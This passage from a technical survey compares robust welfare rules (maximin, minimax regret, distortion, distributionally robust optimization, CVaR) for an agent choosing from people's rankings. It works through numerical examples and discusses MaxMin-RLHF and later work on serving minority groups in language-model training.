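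Nehama shows that breaking ties by the second-worst outcome can make the result depend on irrelevant details. Suppose x gives welfare 0 in one state and 5 in another, while y gives 3 and 0. Both have a worst outcome of 0, and x has the better second-worst. Then divide the first state into two, according to whether it rains, with no effect on anyone's welfare. The outcomes of x become 0, 0 and 5, and those of y become 3, 3 and 0, so y now has the better second-worst. Utility profiles raise a more basic problem, because they vary continuously and so there is usually no second-worst profile.

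An agent can also shrink the plausible set by assuming that a person's utilities for neighbouring options in her ranking differ by at least some small gap, which rules out complete indifference. With three options and a gap of 0.1, each person's utilities consist of a fixed part of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, in the order of her ranking, plus another 0.7 divided in any way that fits the ranking. The worst-case welfare of a lottery is then 0.1 times its average Borda score plus 0.7 times its worst-case welfare without the gap. In the five-person example, the best lottery is still 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, but it no longer ties with any other lottery. The same holds for every gap between 0 and 0.3.

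The assumed gap also solves the problem of the single dissenter, because any gap above 1/99 makes it optimal to choose alternative a outright instead of tossing a coin. But the decision for a hundred people can then depend on whether the agent assumes a gap of 0.01 or 0.02, and the rankings contain no evidence about which is right. Another remedy is to replace the set of profiles with a set of probability distributions that limits how likely widespread indifference can be.

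### How normalization changes the result

The uniform-lottery result depends on unit-sum normalization. Under unit-range normalization, where each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, nobody can any longer be indifferent among all the options. The figures for the five-person example then become the following.

| Option | Lowest welfare | Largest regret | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
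| b | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | 5 | unlimited |

Maximin still chooses a, but regret and distortion now choose b. On this scale, a always has a total of 3 and b has between 2 and 5. The largest possible lead of a over b therefore falls from 3 to 1, while the largest possible lead of b over a stays at 2.

With lotteries, maximin picks a with certainty. The worst profile for any lottery is the one in which everyone cares only about her first choice. The lottery's total utility in that profile is 3 times the probability of a plus 2 times the probability of b, which is highest when a has all the probability. The same argument works for any rankings, so maximin under unit-range is always equivalent to plurality voting, with or without lotteries. It now depends on the ballots, but only on each person's first choice. In the nine-person example, it picks the option that six people rank last. The other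 two rules still select a mixture. Minimax regret puts probability 1/3 on a, with a largest regret of 0.67, and the distortion rule puts 5/11 on a, with a distortion of 1.22.

Nothing in the rankings favours one normalization over the other, so an agent that uses regret or distortion should check whether changing the scale changes its choice, as it does in the five-person example.

### Regret and the options on the menu

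An agent's preference between x and y under minimax regret can depend on a third option that it would never choose. Suppose only two profiles are plausible, and the options have the following total welfare under each.

| Option | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 4 |
| y | 5 | 6 |
| z | 1 | 9 |

If only x and y are available, the largest regret is 2 for x and 3 for y, so the agent chooses x. Adding z raises the best welfare in profile 2 from 6 to 9. The largest regret is now 5 for x, 3 for y and 7 for z, so the agent switches to y. Distortion has the same problem, because it also compares each option with the best one. Without z, distortion is 1.5 for x and 1.6 for y, which favours x, but adding z raises the figure for x to 2.25 and leaves y at 1.6, which favours y. Maximin favours y in both cases, because an option's lowest welfare doesn't depend on which other options are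 available.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives and lets people influence the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) considers planners who choose among projects proposed by competing firms. A firm that wants y to win could submit z without expecting it to be built. The paper finds that, when the possible decisions form a continuous range, a regret-based rule can avoid this problem only by averaging regret over a set of probabilities. The average welfare of the best option is then the same whichever option is chosen, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing expected welfare. The paper suggests measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one, which may make such manipulation harder.

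Manski replies that a decision-maker need not be consistent across menus she will never face. She wants a reasonable choice from the options she has, and in his view any rule that respects dominance is enough for that. This answer is fair when the menu is fixed in advance, but weaker for a group whose members can add options, because a member who proposes z deliberately changes the actual menu.

Adding an option can also change maximin's choice between existing options when the agent works from rankings, because the plausible set depends on the menu. If five people rank a first and four rank b first, maximin without lotteries picks a. Suppose a near-copy of a is added, and three of the five prefer it to the original. Option a then has two first places, the copy has three and b has four, so b wins. Plurality voting is well known for this kind of vote-splitting.

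### Ratios and the position of zero

Distortion has its own difficulty because a ratio grows without limit as the welfare of the chosen option approaches zero. A total of 0.01 where 0.1 was possible counts as a tenfold loss, while 50 where 100 was possible counts as a twofold one. This matters less under unit-sum normalization, where the welfare of all the options adds up to n. The best option then has at least n/m, so a high ratio can't arise when every option is almost worthless. But as Caragiannis and colleagues observe, the distortion rule without lotteries would never choose an option that nobody ranks first, even one that everyone ranks second.

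The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose each person in the nine-person example gets 1 unit of utility from belonging to the group, whatever it decides. If the agent includes this unit, every option gains 9 in total welfare. The differences between options stay the same, and maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choices as before. But the denominator in the distortion formula is now the lowest welfare plus 9, so the distortion of a falls from 6.33 to 1.41 and that of b from 7 to 1.32, and the distortion rule now chooses b. As the added amount grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the ranking by distortion approaches the ranking by regret.

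In return, a ratio doesn't depend on the unit of utility. If everyone's utilities were ten times as large, regret would be ten times as large, but distortion would stay the same. A guarantee of "at least half of what was possible" also makes sense to people who have no feeling for utility points. Regret can be made just as easy to read. RoboVote, a not-for-profit website for group decisions, uses minimax regret to select sets of options and shows users the largest possible error on a scale where all voters' values for all options add up to 1. On that scale, choosing a in the five-person example could give an error of up to 0.4.

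### Comparing the rules on each other's terms

The choice of rule matters because an option that is good by one measure is often not good by the others. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with four acts in which maximin ranks one act first and minimax regret ranks the same act last.

Anunrojwong and colleagues compare the three rules for a seller who sets a price, possibly at random, without knowing how much buyers would pay. If the seller knows only the lowest and highest amounts, maximin recommends charging the lowest, since every buyer might be willing to pay only that much. If she also knows the average, the policy that minimizes the largest regret can guarantee as little as 45% of the revenue that maximin guarantees, and the smallest achievable largest regret can be as little as 58% of maximin's. If she knows the average and the upper limit, a single policy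 can always reach at least 92% of the best possible score on all three measures, although none of the three original policies guarantees more than 68%. If she knows the median instead of the average, the best guarantee is 61%.

The same calculation gives similar results for the five-person example. The maximin lottery scores 60% on regret and 72% on distortion. The lottery that minimizes regret scores 84% on lowest welfare and 95% on distortion. The lottery that minimizes distortion scores at least 87% on every measure, and no other lottery does noticeably better.

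Caragiannis and colleagues compared the regret and distortion rules, both without lotteries, on typical cases rather than worst ones. They simulated groups of eight people choosing one to four of ten options, with 10,000 runs per setting. Some utilities were random, and some came from a dataset in which more than 50,000 people rated jokes. Others were drawn at random to fit real rankings, such as those of sushi and T-shirt designs. In every experiment, the regret rule did better on average than the distortion rule, even when the measure was distortion. It also beat nine well-known voting rules in every setting except the choice of a single joke.

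A likely reason is that the distortion rule puts weight on first places, because its worst case is one in which everyone who ranks the chosen option first is indifferent. Such a case is plausible but unusual. In the nine-person example, averaging over all unit-sum utilities that fit each ranking gives an expected total of 2.94 for b and 1.94 for a. Minimax regret picks b, while maximin and distortion pick a. The ranking experiments depend on the assumption that utilities are random in this way, but the joke ratings came from real people and also favoured regret over distortion.

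## Guarding against the worst distribution over profiles

An agent may know too little to settle on one probability distribution over utility profiles and still have good reason to doubt that everyone in a group is indifferent. It can then keep a set of distributions that it considers reasonable, and judge each choice by its expected welfare under the worst of them. The distributionally robust welfare of an option or lottery x is

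min E_P[W(x, u)],

where E_P is the average when the profile u follows the distribution P, and the minimum covers every P in the set. The agent chooses the x with the highest value. Operations researchers call this method distributionally robust optimization, and economists know the criterion as maxmin expected utility.

Expected welfare and maximin welfare are the two extremes of this approach. If the set of distributions contains only one, the agent maximizes expected welfare. If it contains every distribution over the plausible profiles, the agent follows maximin, because expected welfare is lowest when all the probability is on the worst profile.

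*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents the method as a response to problems with both maximin and expected welfare. Maximin can be too conservative because it treats a far-fetched profile just like a likely one. Expected welfare can be sensitive to errors in the distribution, and choosing the option with the highest estimate makes this worse, because that option is more likely than others to be overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

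### Two distributions in the five-person example

In the running example, three people rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Suppose each person has one of her three corner functions, so she cares only about her top option, likes her top two equally, or is indifferent among all three. An "even" distribution gives each function a probability of 1/3. A "lukewarm" distribution gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, in that order, so indifference is more likely. The table shows each option's total welfare if all five people have the same type of corner function, and its expected welfare under the two distributions.

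| Option | All care only about the top option | All like the top two equally | All are indifferent | Expected, even | Expected, lukewarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.06 | 1.83 |
| b | 2 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 1.17 |

An agent that trusts the even distribution is indifferent between a and b. An agent that guards against both distributions chooses b, because b's lower value under the two is 2.00 and a's is 1.83. A lottery between them doesn't help, since b is at least as good as a under both distributions. But an agent that guards against every profile and must choose a single option picks a, because a's total never falls below 1, while b's can fall to 0.67.

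In the profile that limits b to 0.67, the three people care only about a and the other two are indifferent. If people's utilities are independent, this profile has probability 1/243 under the even distribution and 1/864 under the lukewarm one, so it barely affects either average. The profile also requires people with different rankings to differ in how strongly they care. If everyone has the same three probabilities, the expected lead of a over b is the probability of caring only about the top option minus the probability of liking the top two equally. Even an agent that allows for all such shared probabilities would choose b, whose worst case is 1.67, compared with 1.5 for a.

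Expected total welfare depends only on people's average utilities, so a set of distributions affects the choice only through the average profiles it allows. The agent in effect applies maximin to these average profiles. Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as the usual starting point of distributionally robust optimization, assumed that only the mean and variance of demand were known. An agent that maximizes total welfare would need only the averages, not the variances.

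Working with averages also helps with the single dissenter, where 99 people prefer a to b and one prefers b to a. Maximin leads to a coin toss in this case because all 99 might be indifferent. If the agent assumes only that each person's utilities for a and b differ by at least g in expectation, the lowest expected total for a is 99(1 + g)/2, which exceeds the coin toss's 50 once g is above 1/99. The earlier repair had the same threshold but required a gap in every plausible profile. This assumption is weaker, since any of the 99 may turn out to be indifferent.

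### Chi-squared balls and the mean-dispersion formula

An agent can define a set of distributions by choosing a reference distribution and including every distribution within some distance of it, instead of listing them individually. Such a set is called a ball, and the distance is its radius.

A common measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence. If the reference gives profile i the probability p_i and another distribution gives it q_i, the divergence is the sum of (q_i − p_i)²/p_i over all the profiles. The lowest expected welfare in a ball of radius r then has a simple form. Let W_i be an option's welfare at profile i, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its welfare under the reference. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, moving from p to q changes expected welfare by

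Σ (q_i − p_i)(W_i − μ) = Σ [(q_i − p_i)/√p_i] × [√p_i (W_i − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most the square root of Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i times the square root of Σ p_i (W_i − μ)². The first root is at most √r and the second is σ, so

worst expected welfare ≥ μ − √r × σ.

This is the mean-dispersion formula. The two sides are equal when the probabilities are

q_i = p_i [1 − √r (W_i − μ)/σ],

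which makes profiles with above-average welfare less likely and those with below-average welfare more likely. The formula is exact if none of these probabilities is negative, which means that √r times the gap between the option's highest welfare and its mean must not exceed σ. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give this argument for losses and equally weighted samples, and *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) states the condition for problems where more is better. Duchi and Namkoong define the divergence with an extra factor of 1/2, so their formula contains √(2r).

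In the example, suppose that all five people are of the same type and that the three types are equally likely. The lukewarm distribution then has a divergence of exactly 1/6 from the reference, so a ball of that radius contains it along with many others. Options a and b both have a mean of 2.06, but the standard deviation is 0.67 for a and 0.34 for b. The formula is exact here and gives 1.78 for a and 1.92 for b. The worst distribution gives the three types probabilities of 0.14, 0.45 and 0.41 for a, and 0.36, 0.16 and 0.49 for b. A lottery that picks a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4 does slightly better than either, at 1.94, because its total is 2.25 whether everyone is of the first or the second type.

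The result also depends on how people's utilities vary together. If each person's type is drawn independently, the average utilities don't change, but a and b now have the same standard deviation, 0.54. A coin toss between them has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.20, because a tends to do well when b does badly. At a radius of 0.1, where the formula is still exact, a and b are each worth 1.89 and the coin toss is worth 1.99. So the agent has to specify the joint distribution of everyone's utilities to use the ball.

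When the condition for exactness fails, the formula is too pessimistic. Suppose x gives a welfare of 1 in each of ten equally likely profiles, while y gives 1 in nine of them and 2 in the tenth. The mean for y is 1.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so with √r = 0.5 the formula gives 0.95 for y and 1 for x. The agent would prefer x even though y is never worse. The worst case over the ball is 1 for both. Minimizing over the distributions in the ball never ranks y below x, because y's expected welfare is at least as high under each of them. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes a related point about portfolios, where a plain variance penalty also penalizes unusually good results and the robust version penalizes only the downside. For equally weighted samples, Duchi and Namkoong's bounds imply that the formula is too low by at most r times the range of possible welfare.

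Other smooth divergences give nearly the same penalty for small balls when welfare is bounded. Kuhn and colleagues show that, after rescaling the divergence, the worst expected value is below the reference mean by √r × σ, up to an error that shrinks faster than √r. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), the penalty is √(2r) × σ, which is exact if welfare is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable approximation for the total welfare of a large group whose utilities are independent.

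An agent can also do without a radius and charge each distribution a price for moving away from the reference. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use this version to choose among a language model's possible responses. With a price of 1/β per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst value of expected welfare plus the price is

−(1/β) × log E[e^(−βW)],

where E is the average under the reference. For β = 1 and equally likely shared types, this gives 1.87 for a and 2.00 for b. Adding a constant to everyone's utility adds the same amount to every option's score, so the zero point doesn't matter. The unit does, since doubling all utilities has the same effect on the choice as doubling β.

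### Wasserstein balls

A chi-squared ball can't include a distribution that gives positive probability to a profile with zero probability under the reference, because the divergence would be infinite. If the reference comes from a sample, the agent therefore ignores every profile it didn't observe. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. Moving sand from one profile to another takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between the profiles, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other.

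The worst expected welfare in a Wasserstein ball is at least μ − r × L, where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that an option's welfare can change per unit of distance between profiles. The penalty, r × L, no longer depends on how much welfare varies under the reference. The bound is exact for total welfare if utilities can take any value, because total welfare is linear in the utilities. If the plausible set restricts utilities, the actual penalty may be smaller because some of the harmful moves would leave the set.

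The agent's choice can therefore depend on how it measures the distance between profiles. Suppose it adds up the largest change in each person's utilities. Then L is 1 for every option and every lottery, so the penalty is always the same and the agent makes the choice with the highest expected welfare under the reference. If it instead uses ordinary straight-line distance over all the utilities in the profile, L for five people is √5, or about 2.24, for a single option and about 1.58 for an even chance of two. Options a and b have the same expected welfare under the even distribution, so the agent would now toss a coin between them. Under straight-line distance, changing everyone's utilities for two options by a given amount counts as a larger change than doing so for one, so a lottery is better protected.

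An agent can make better use of this flexibility by heavily penalizing changes to utilities it has measured well. The worst distribution then mainly changes the utilities the agent knows least about.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the average welfare in the worst share α of cases under one distribution. If α is 5%, the agent maximizes average welfare in the worst 5% of cases and ignores the rest. If including all of a profile's probability would exceed α, only the part needed to reach α counts. In the example with equally likely shared types, the worst half of cases for option a consists of the total of 1.5, which has probability 1/3, and half of the cases with a total of 1.67, for an average of 1.56. For option b, it consists of the total of 1.67 and half of the cases with a total of 2, for an average of 1.78.

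Lobo and colleagues use an equivalent definition:

CVaR_α(x) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[max(b − W, 0)] },

where b here is a number rather than an option. Raising b by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the second by the same amount times the share of cases below b, divided by α. This is worthwhile until the share of cases below b reaches α, so the best b is the cut-off for the worst α of cases. Subtracting the average shortfall from the cut-off within those cases leaves their average welfare.

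Conditional value at risk starts from a single reference distribution, but it is also a form of distributionally robust welfare. It equals the lowest expected welfare over all distributions that give no profile more than 1/α times its reference probability. The worst such distribution gives the worst profiles this maximum probability until the probabilities sum to 1, so it covers exactly the worst share α of the reference distribution. An α of 1 gives expected welfare, and as α approaches 0, the value falls to the lowest welfare possible under the reference distribution. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues note that every coherent risk measure, meaning one with a few standard properties, is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

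These sets are also related to the balls above. If no probability rises by a factor of more than 1/α, the chi-squared divergence is at most 1/α − 1. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a bound of this kind. When α = 1/2 the bound is 1, so the average of the worst half of cases is never lower than μ − σ. Conditional value at risk also appears when the agent uses total variation, which measures how much probability has to move, regardless of how far. The worst distribution moves probability r from the best profiles to the worst one. Expected welfare is then r times the lowest welfare plus (1 − r) times the average of the worst 1 − r of cases. With r = 1/6 in the example, this is 1.81 for a and 1.92 for b.

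When people's utilities are jointly normally distributed (also called Gaussian), so is total welfare, and Lobo and colleagues give the formula

CVaR_α(x) = μ − [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] × σ.

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a share α of the standard normal distribution lies, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. The multiple of σ is about 0.80 for the worst half of cases, 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. In the earlier example, an option has an estimated utility of 0.5 for each of 100 people, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, and it averages about 47.9 over the worst 5% of cases. If a single flaw in the prediction model moved all the errors together, the standard deviation would be 10 and that average would fall to about 29.4.

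Lobo and colleagues tested this approach on reviewers' bids for papers at three editions of the AI conference AAMAS. On a yes-or-no version of the 2015 bids, the assignment with the highest estimated total matched the best possible average over the worst 1% of cases to two decimal places. But its guaranteed welfare over a set of score tables with 70% coverage was zero. Optimizing for the worst case in that set produced a noticeably different assignment, which lowered both the estimated total and the average over the worst 1% by 8%. Guarding against bad cases therefore made little difference here if the distribution is trusted. Optimizing for the worst 1% became more valuable when the researchers artificially increased the noise in a Gaussian version of the data.

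### Choosing the radius

The radius limits how far the true distribution may lie from the reference. A larger radius can only lower an option's worst expected welfare, and each further increase of the same size lowers it by less. In the mean-dispersion formula, raising the radius from 0 to 0.01 lowers worst expected welfare by 0.1 standard deviations, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers it by another 0.1. *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) finds the same pattern in an investment problem. Even a small radius can therefore noticeably affect the choice.

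If the agent has a sample of profiles, it can choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with a stated probability. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) notes that this radius typically has to depend on the dimension of the data. This is a serious drawback for utility profiles, whose dimension is the number of people times the number of options.

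The agent can use a much smaller ball if it only needs a reliable lower bound on the welfare of the options it is comparing. Duchi and Namkoong use a radius proportional to log(1/δ)/n for n samples and an acceptable failure probability of δ. Zou and colleagues use a constant times log(K/δ)/n for K candidate responses, and recommend tuning the constant on separate data. With three options, a failure probability of 5% and a constant of 1, the penalty is 0.20 standard deviations for 100 samples and 0.02 for 10,000.

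These formulas apply to errors from a limited sample. Zou and colleagues have repeated ratings of each response, so they can estimate the distribution of satisfaction among raters directly. Rankings like the five in the example can't establish whether the even or the lukewarm distribution is closer to the truth, even if there are a million of them. An agent that shrank its ball as more rankings came in would become confident in a distribution it had only assumed. It would need evidence about the strength of preferences, such as choices between lotteries, to justify a smaller radius.

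Without such evidence, the radius depends partly on the agent's attitude to uncertainty. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) points out that the size of the set reflects both how little the agent knows and how cautious it is. Someone who sees only the radius can't tell how much of it comes from caution.

The agent can make the judgment easier by calculating the radius at which its choice changes. Suppose its reference distribution gives the three shared types probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Option a then has higher expected welfare than b (2.15 against 2.05) but also a higher standard deviation (0.70 against 0.33). The agent should choose a if the radius of its chi-squared ball is below about 0.07, and b if it is above. At that radius, the worst distribution for a has probabilities of about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.36. The agent can then ask whether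 it has grounds for ruling out those probabilities, which is easier to answer than whether 0.07 is the right radius.

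## The worst profile and the worst-off person

Most of the rules so far protect the total of people's utilities against the agent's uncertainty about them. A guaranteed total can still leave one person with nothing. Protecting that person requires taking the minimum over people instead of over profiles. The two minimums are easy to confuse because researchers call both "robust" or "max-min". For instance, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses "robust" to refer to the worst-off group, not to unknown utilities.

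The agent takes the minimum over profiles because it doesn't know everyone's exact utilities. If it learned them, only one profile would remain and this minimum would have no effect. The minimum over people would matter just as much as before, because it is based on a view about fairness.

### Four rules for two people

Suppose an agent is choosing an evening out for Ann and Ben, and two profiles are plausible. In profile 1, Ann loves the band and is the football fan, and both enjoy walking. In profile 2, Ann is lukewarm about the band, Ben is the football fan, and neither enjoys walking. When the agent needs probabilities, it assigns 1/2 to each profile. The table lists Ann's utility first.

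| Option | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Expected sum | Worst-case sum | Expected minimum | Worst-case minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10, 1 | 3, 1 | **7.5** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | 6, 1 | 1, 6 | 7 | **7** | 1 | 1 |
| Hike | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| Film | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **2** |

Each rule picks a different option. The concert has the highest average total, although Ben gets almost nothing from it. The match guarantees a total of 7 because one of them is a fan, but the other is always bored. The hike has the highest average utility for whoever ends up worse off. Only the film guarantees both of them a utility of 2.

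The order in which the agent averages and takes the minimum also matters. On average, the match gives Ann and Ben 3.5 each, and the hike gives them 3 each. An agent that compares people's average utilities would therefore choose the match, even though one of the two is certain to get only 1. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum finds the worse-off person's utility in each profile before averaging, so it chooses the hike.

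*Optimal Voting* (2026) studies expected welfare when the agent sees only rankings, for a family of welfare functions called power means. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the power mean is

[(u₁^p + ... + uₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. It approaches the geometric mean, which corresponds to Nash welfare, as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The agent can therefore favour the worse-off to any degree, just as it can choose how cautious to be about profiles. In the example, the hike already has the highest expected welfare at p = 0. The match has the highest worst-case welfare until p falls to about −0.5, when the film's becomes higher.

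### Finding the worst case one group at a time

An agent that cares about both minimums has to find the worst profile for a welfare function that may itself contain a minimum. As Lobo and colleagues found, it can look for each group's worst case separately if the groups' plausible sets are independent. For a given allocation and a welfare function W that never falls when a group's utility rises, worst-case welfare is then

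W(lowest utility of group 1, ..., lowest utility of group g).

Welfare can't fall below its value when every group has its lowest plausible utility, because no plausible profile gives any group less. It can reach that value because the sets are independent, so some plausible profile gives all the groups their lowest utilities at once.

The result covers the sum, the minimum and the product of non-negative utilities. The agent must still choose the allocation for all groups at once, since the groups compete for the same resources. Regret and distortion need a different method, because raising a group's utilities can also raise the welfare of the best alternative.

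As in the bus-line example, adding up separate worst cases is too pessimistic when people's utilities are coupled. Ann's and Ben's lowest utilities for the match add up to 2, but their total is always 7. Coupling doesn't affect the worst-case minimum, which is the lowest number in the match's row of utilities. The agent finds the same number whether it searches person by person or profile by profile. Lobo and colleagues introduce independence to swap the two minimums, but the swap is valid without it. Independence does make each group's set easier to describe and the computation easier.

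### Why protect groups instead of individuals

Lobo and colleagues argue that uncertainty will always leave somebody with a utility of zero in a large allocation, so they don't try to protect the worst-off individual.

Suppose a conference assigns three reviewers to each of 10,000 papers, and each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being useless for the paper. A paper then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no useful review, so about ten papers will get none. The minimum over papers is almost certain to be zero under any similar assignment, so it doesn't help the agent choose an assignment. If the organizers instead divide the papers into four equal groups, the share of useful reviews in each group will rarely fall below 0.89.

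Worst-case sets lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the set limits the total squared error in the scores to just enough to reduce one paper's three scores from 1 to 0. The same total squared error, spread over 2,500 papers, lowers their average score by at most 0.02.

Under this solution, a group can do well while one of its papers gets nothing, because each group's utility is an average over its members. The outcome also depends on how the agent draws the groups. The conference data in the experiments had no groups, so Lobo and colleagues created four by clustering.

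### MaxMin-RLHF

In 2024, researchers also began using the minimum over groups to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. The developer fits a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of response people choose, and then trains the language model to score highly without changing too much from the model it started as.

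In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) object that a single reward model averages the preferences of everyone who gave feedback. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short, for a particular group, of one trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. But when groups want different things, any single model falls short for some group, even a model trained to help the worst-off group. So the theorem explains how pooling hurts minorities but doesn't show that max-min is the right remedy.

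Their method works as follows:

1. The developer decides on a number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and collects several comparisons from every person.
2. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that makes her choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
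4. It finds the group with the lowest average reward from the language model's current responses, adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, and repeats.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for data that come from several unlabelled sources. Step 4 aims for the language model π that maximizes

min over groups g of { E[r_g] − β × KL(π, π₀) },

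where r_g is the learned reward of group g, π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the price of moving away from π₀.

This method takes the minimum over groups. It treats the learned rewards and the group assignments as exact, so it offers no protection if they are wrong. It also averages over prompts before taking the minimum, so a group can do badly on some topics if it does well on others.

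Finding the group with the lowest reward also requires a common scale, which preference comparisons don't provide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice, but it can change which group is lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. The simulated feedback was split, with 80% favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. A single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences hardly conflict.

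The larger test used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 chose each trained model's responses over those of the original Tulu2-7B when judging by group A's preferences and by group B's.

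| Training method | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, A ten times larger | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for group B than a single reward model trained on lopsided data, and no worse for group A. But its separate reward models were trained on equal amounts of data from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the second row. There the advantage is at most 8 percentage points and mostly below 3, which may be due to chance with only 50 test prompts. The experiment also doesn't show how the method performs when a group provides little feedback.

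### What later work changed

Later work largely agrees that averaging neglects minority groups, and most of the criticism concerns the proposed solution. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds this neglect, although it uses controlled data and fixed clusters.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested the case that the first experiments left out. In its version of the film-review task, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the smaller group did roughly as well as the larger one. This is because each reward model learns only from its own group, so if the minority provides 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its model has 100 to learn from. If that minority is also the worst-off group, a rule that gives priority to the worst-off depends on the reward model with the least data.

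Their alternative assumes that all groups care about some of the same features but weigh them differently. It learns the features from everyone's comparisons and each group's weights from that group's comparisons alone. In another film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive reviews but also wanted them short. With a 1% minority, that group's average score was 0.687 under the new method and 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.808 for training on the true rewards.

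On school mathematics problems, the majority preferred brief answers and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The new method did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority share was 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that chance differences between training runs had a large effect.

Mukherjee and colleagues' algorithm takes both minimums. It subtracts a margin for estimation error from each group's estimated reward, then finds the lowest group. Because the groups share their features, the margin is the same for all of them. The margin therefore steers the language model away from responses the data cover poorly, but doesn't change which group counts as worst off. With separate confidence sets, a group with less data would usually get a larger margin and so more priority.

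Other criticisms are practical. *MPO* (2025) objects to the computation needed to train several reward models and to unstable training when objectives compete, so it combines preferences in a later processing step. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that one comparison per person isn't enough for any egalitarian rule. An even split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem only if the developer has several comparisons from each person and knows who made them.

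### A small group with extreme preferences

The minimum does not depend on the size of each group. Suppose one style of response gives 99 people a reward of 10 and one person a reward of 1, while another style gives everyone 1.1. If that one person counts as a group, max-min chooses the second style, and 99 people each lose 8.9 so that one person can gain 0.1.

The sum has the opposite weakness. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers a population split 99% to 1% between two types of people with completely different preferences. Maximizing total welfare then serves only the majority. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a similar case to argue for the minimum. One policy gives Δ more reward than another under most preferences, but Δ less under the small share ε that are hardest to satisfy. Its average advantage is (1 − 2ε)Δ, so an agent that maximizes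 the average will choose it whenever ε is below one half. The minimum favours the other policy, however small ε is. The gain and the loss are equal in this case, but in the example with 99 people the minimum makes the same choice when the gain is 89 times as large as the loss.

A group that no response can satisfy causes a different problem. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with zero welfare makes both the minimum and the product of people's welfare zero, whatever happens to everyone else. In MaxMin-RLHF, if the group with the lowest reward gets the same reward from every response, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model varies. The best choice is then to leave the model unchanged and ignore everyone's feedback.

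One solution is to measure each group's shortfall from the best it could get and minimize the largest shortfall, which is minimax regret across groups. A group that nothing can please then has no shortfall and no influence. Adding a constant to a group's rewards also changes nothing, but the unit of reward still matters, so a group can dominate by having, or claiming to have, very strong preferences.

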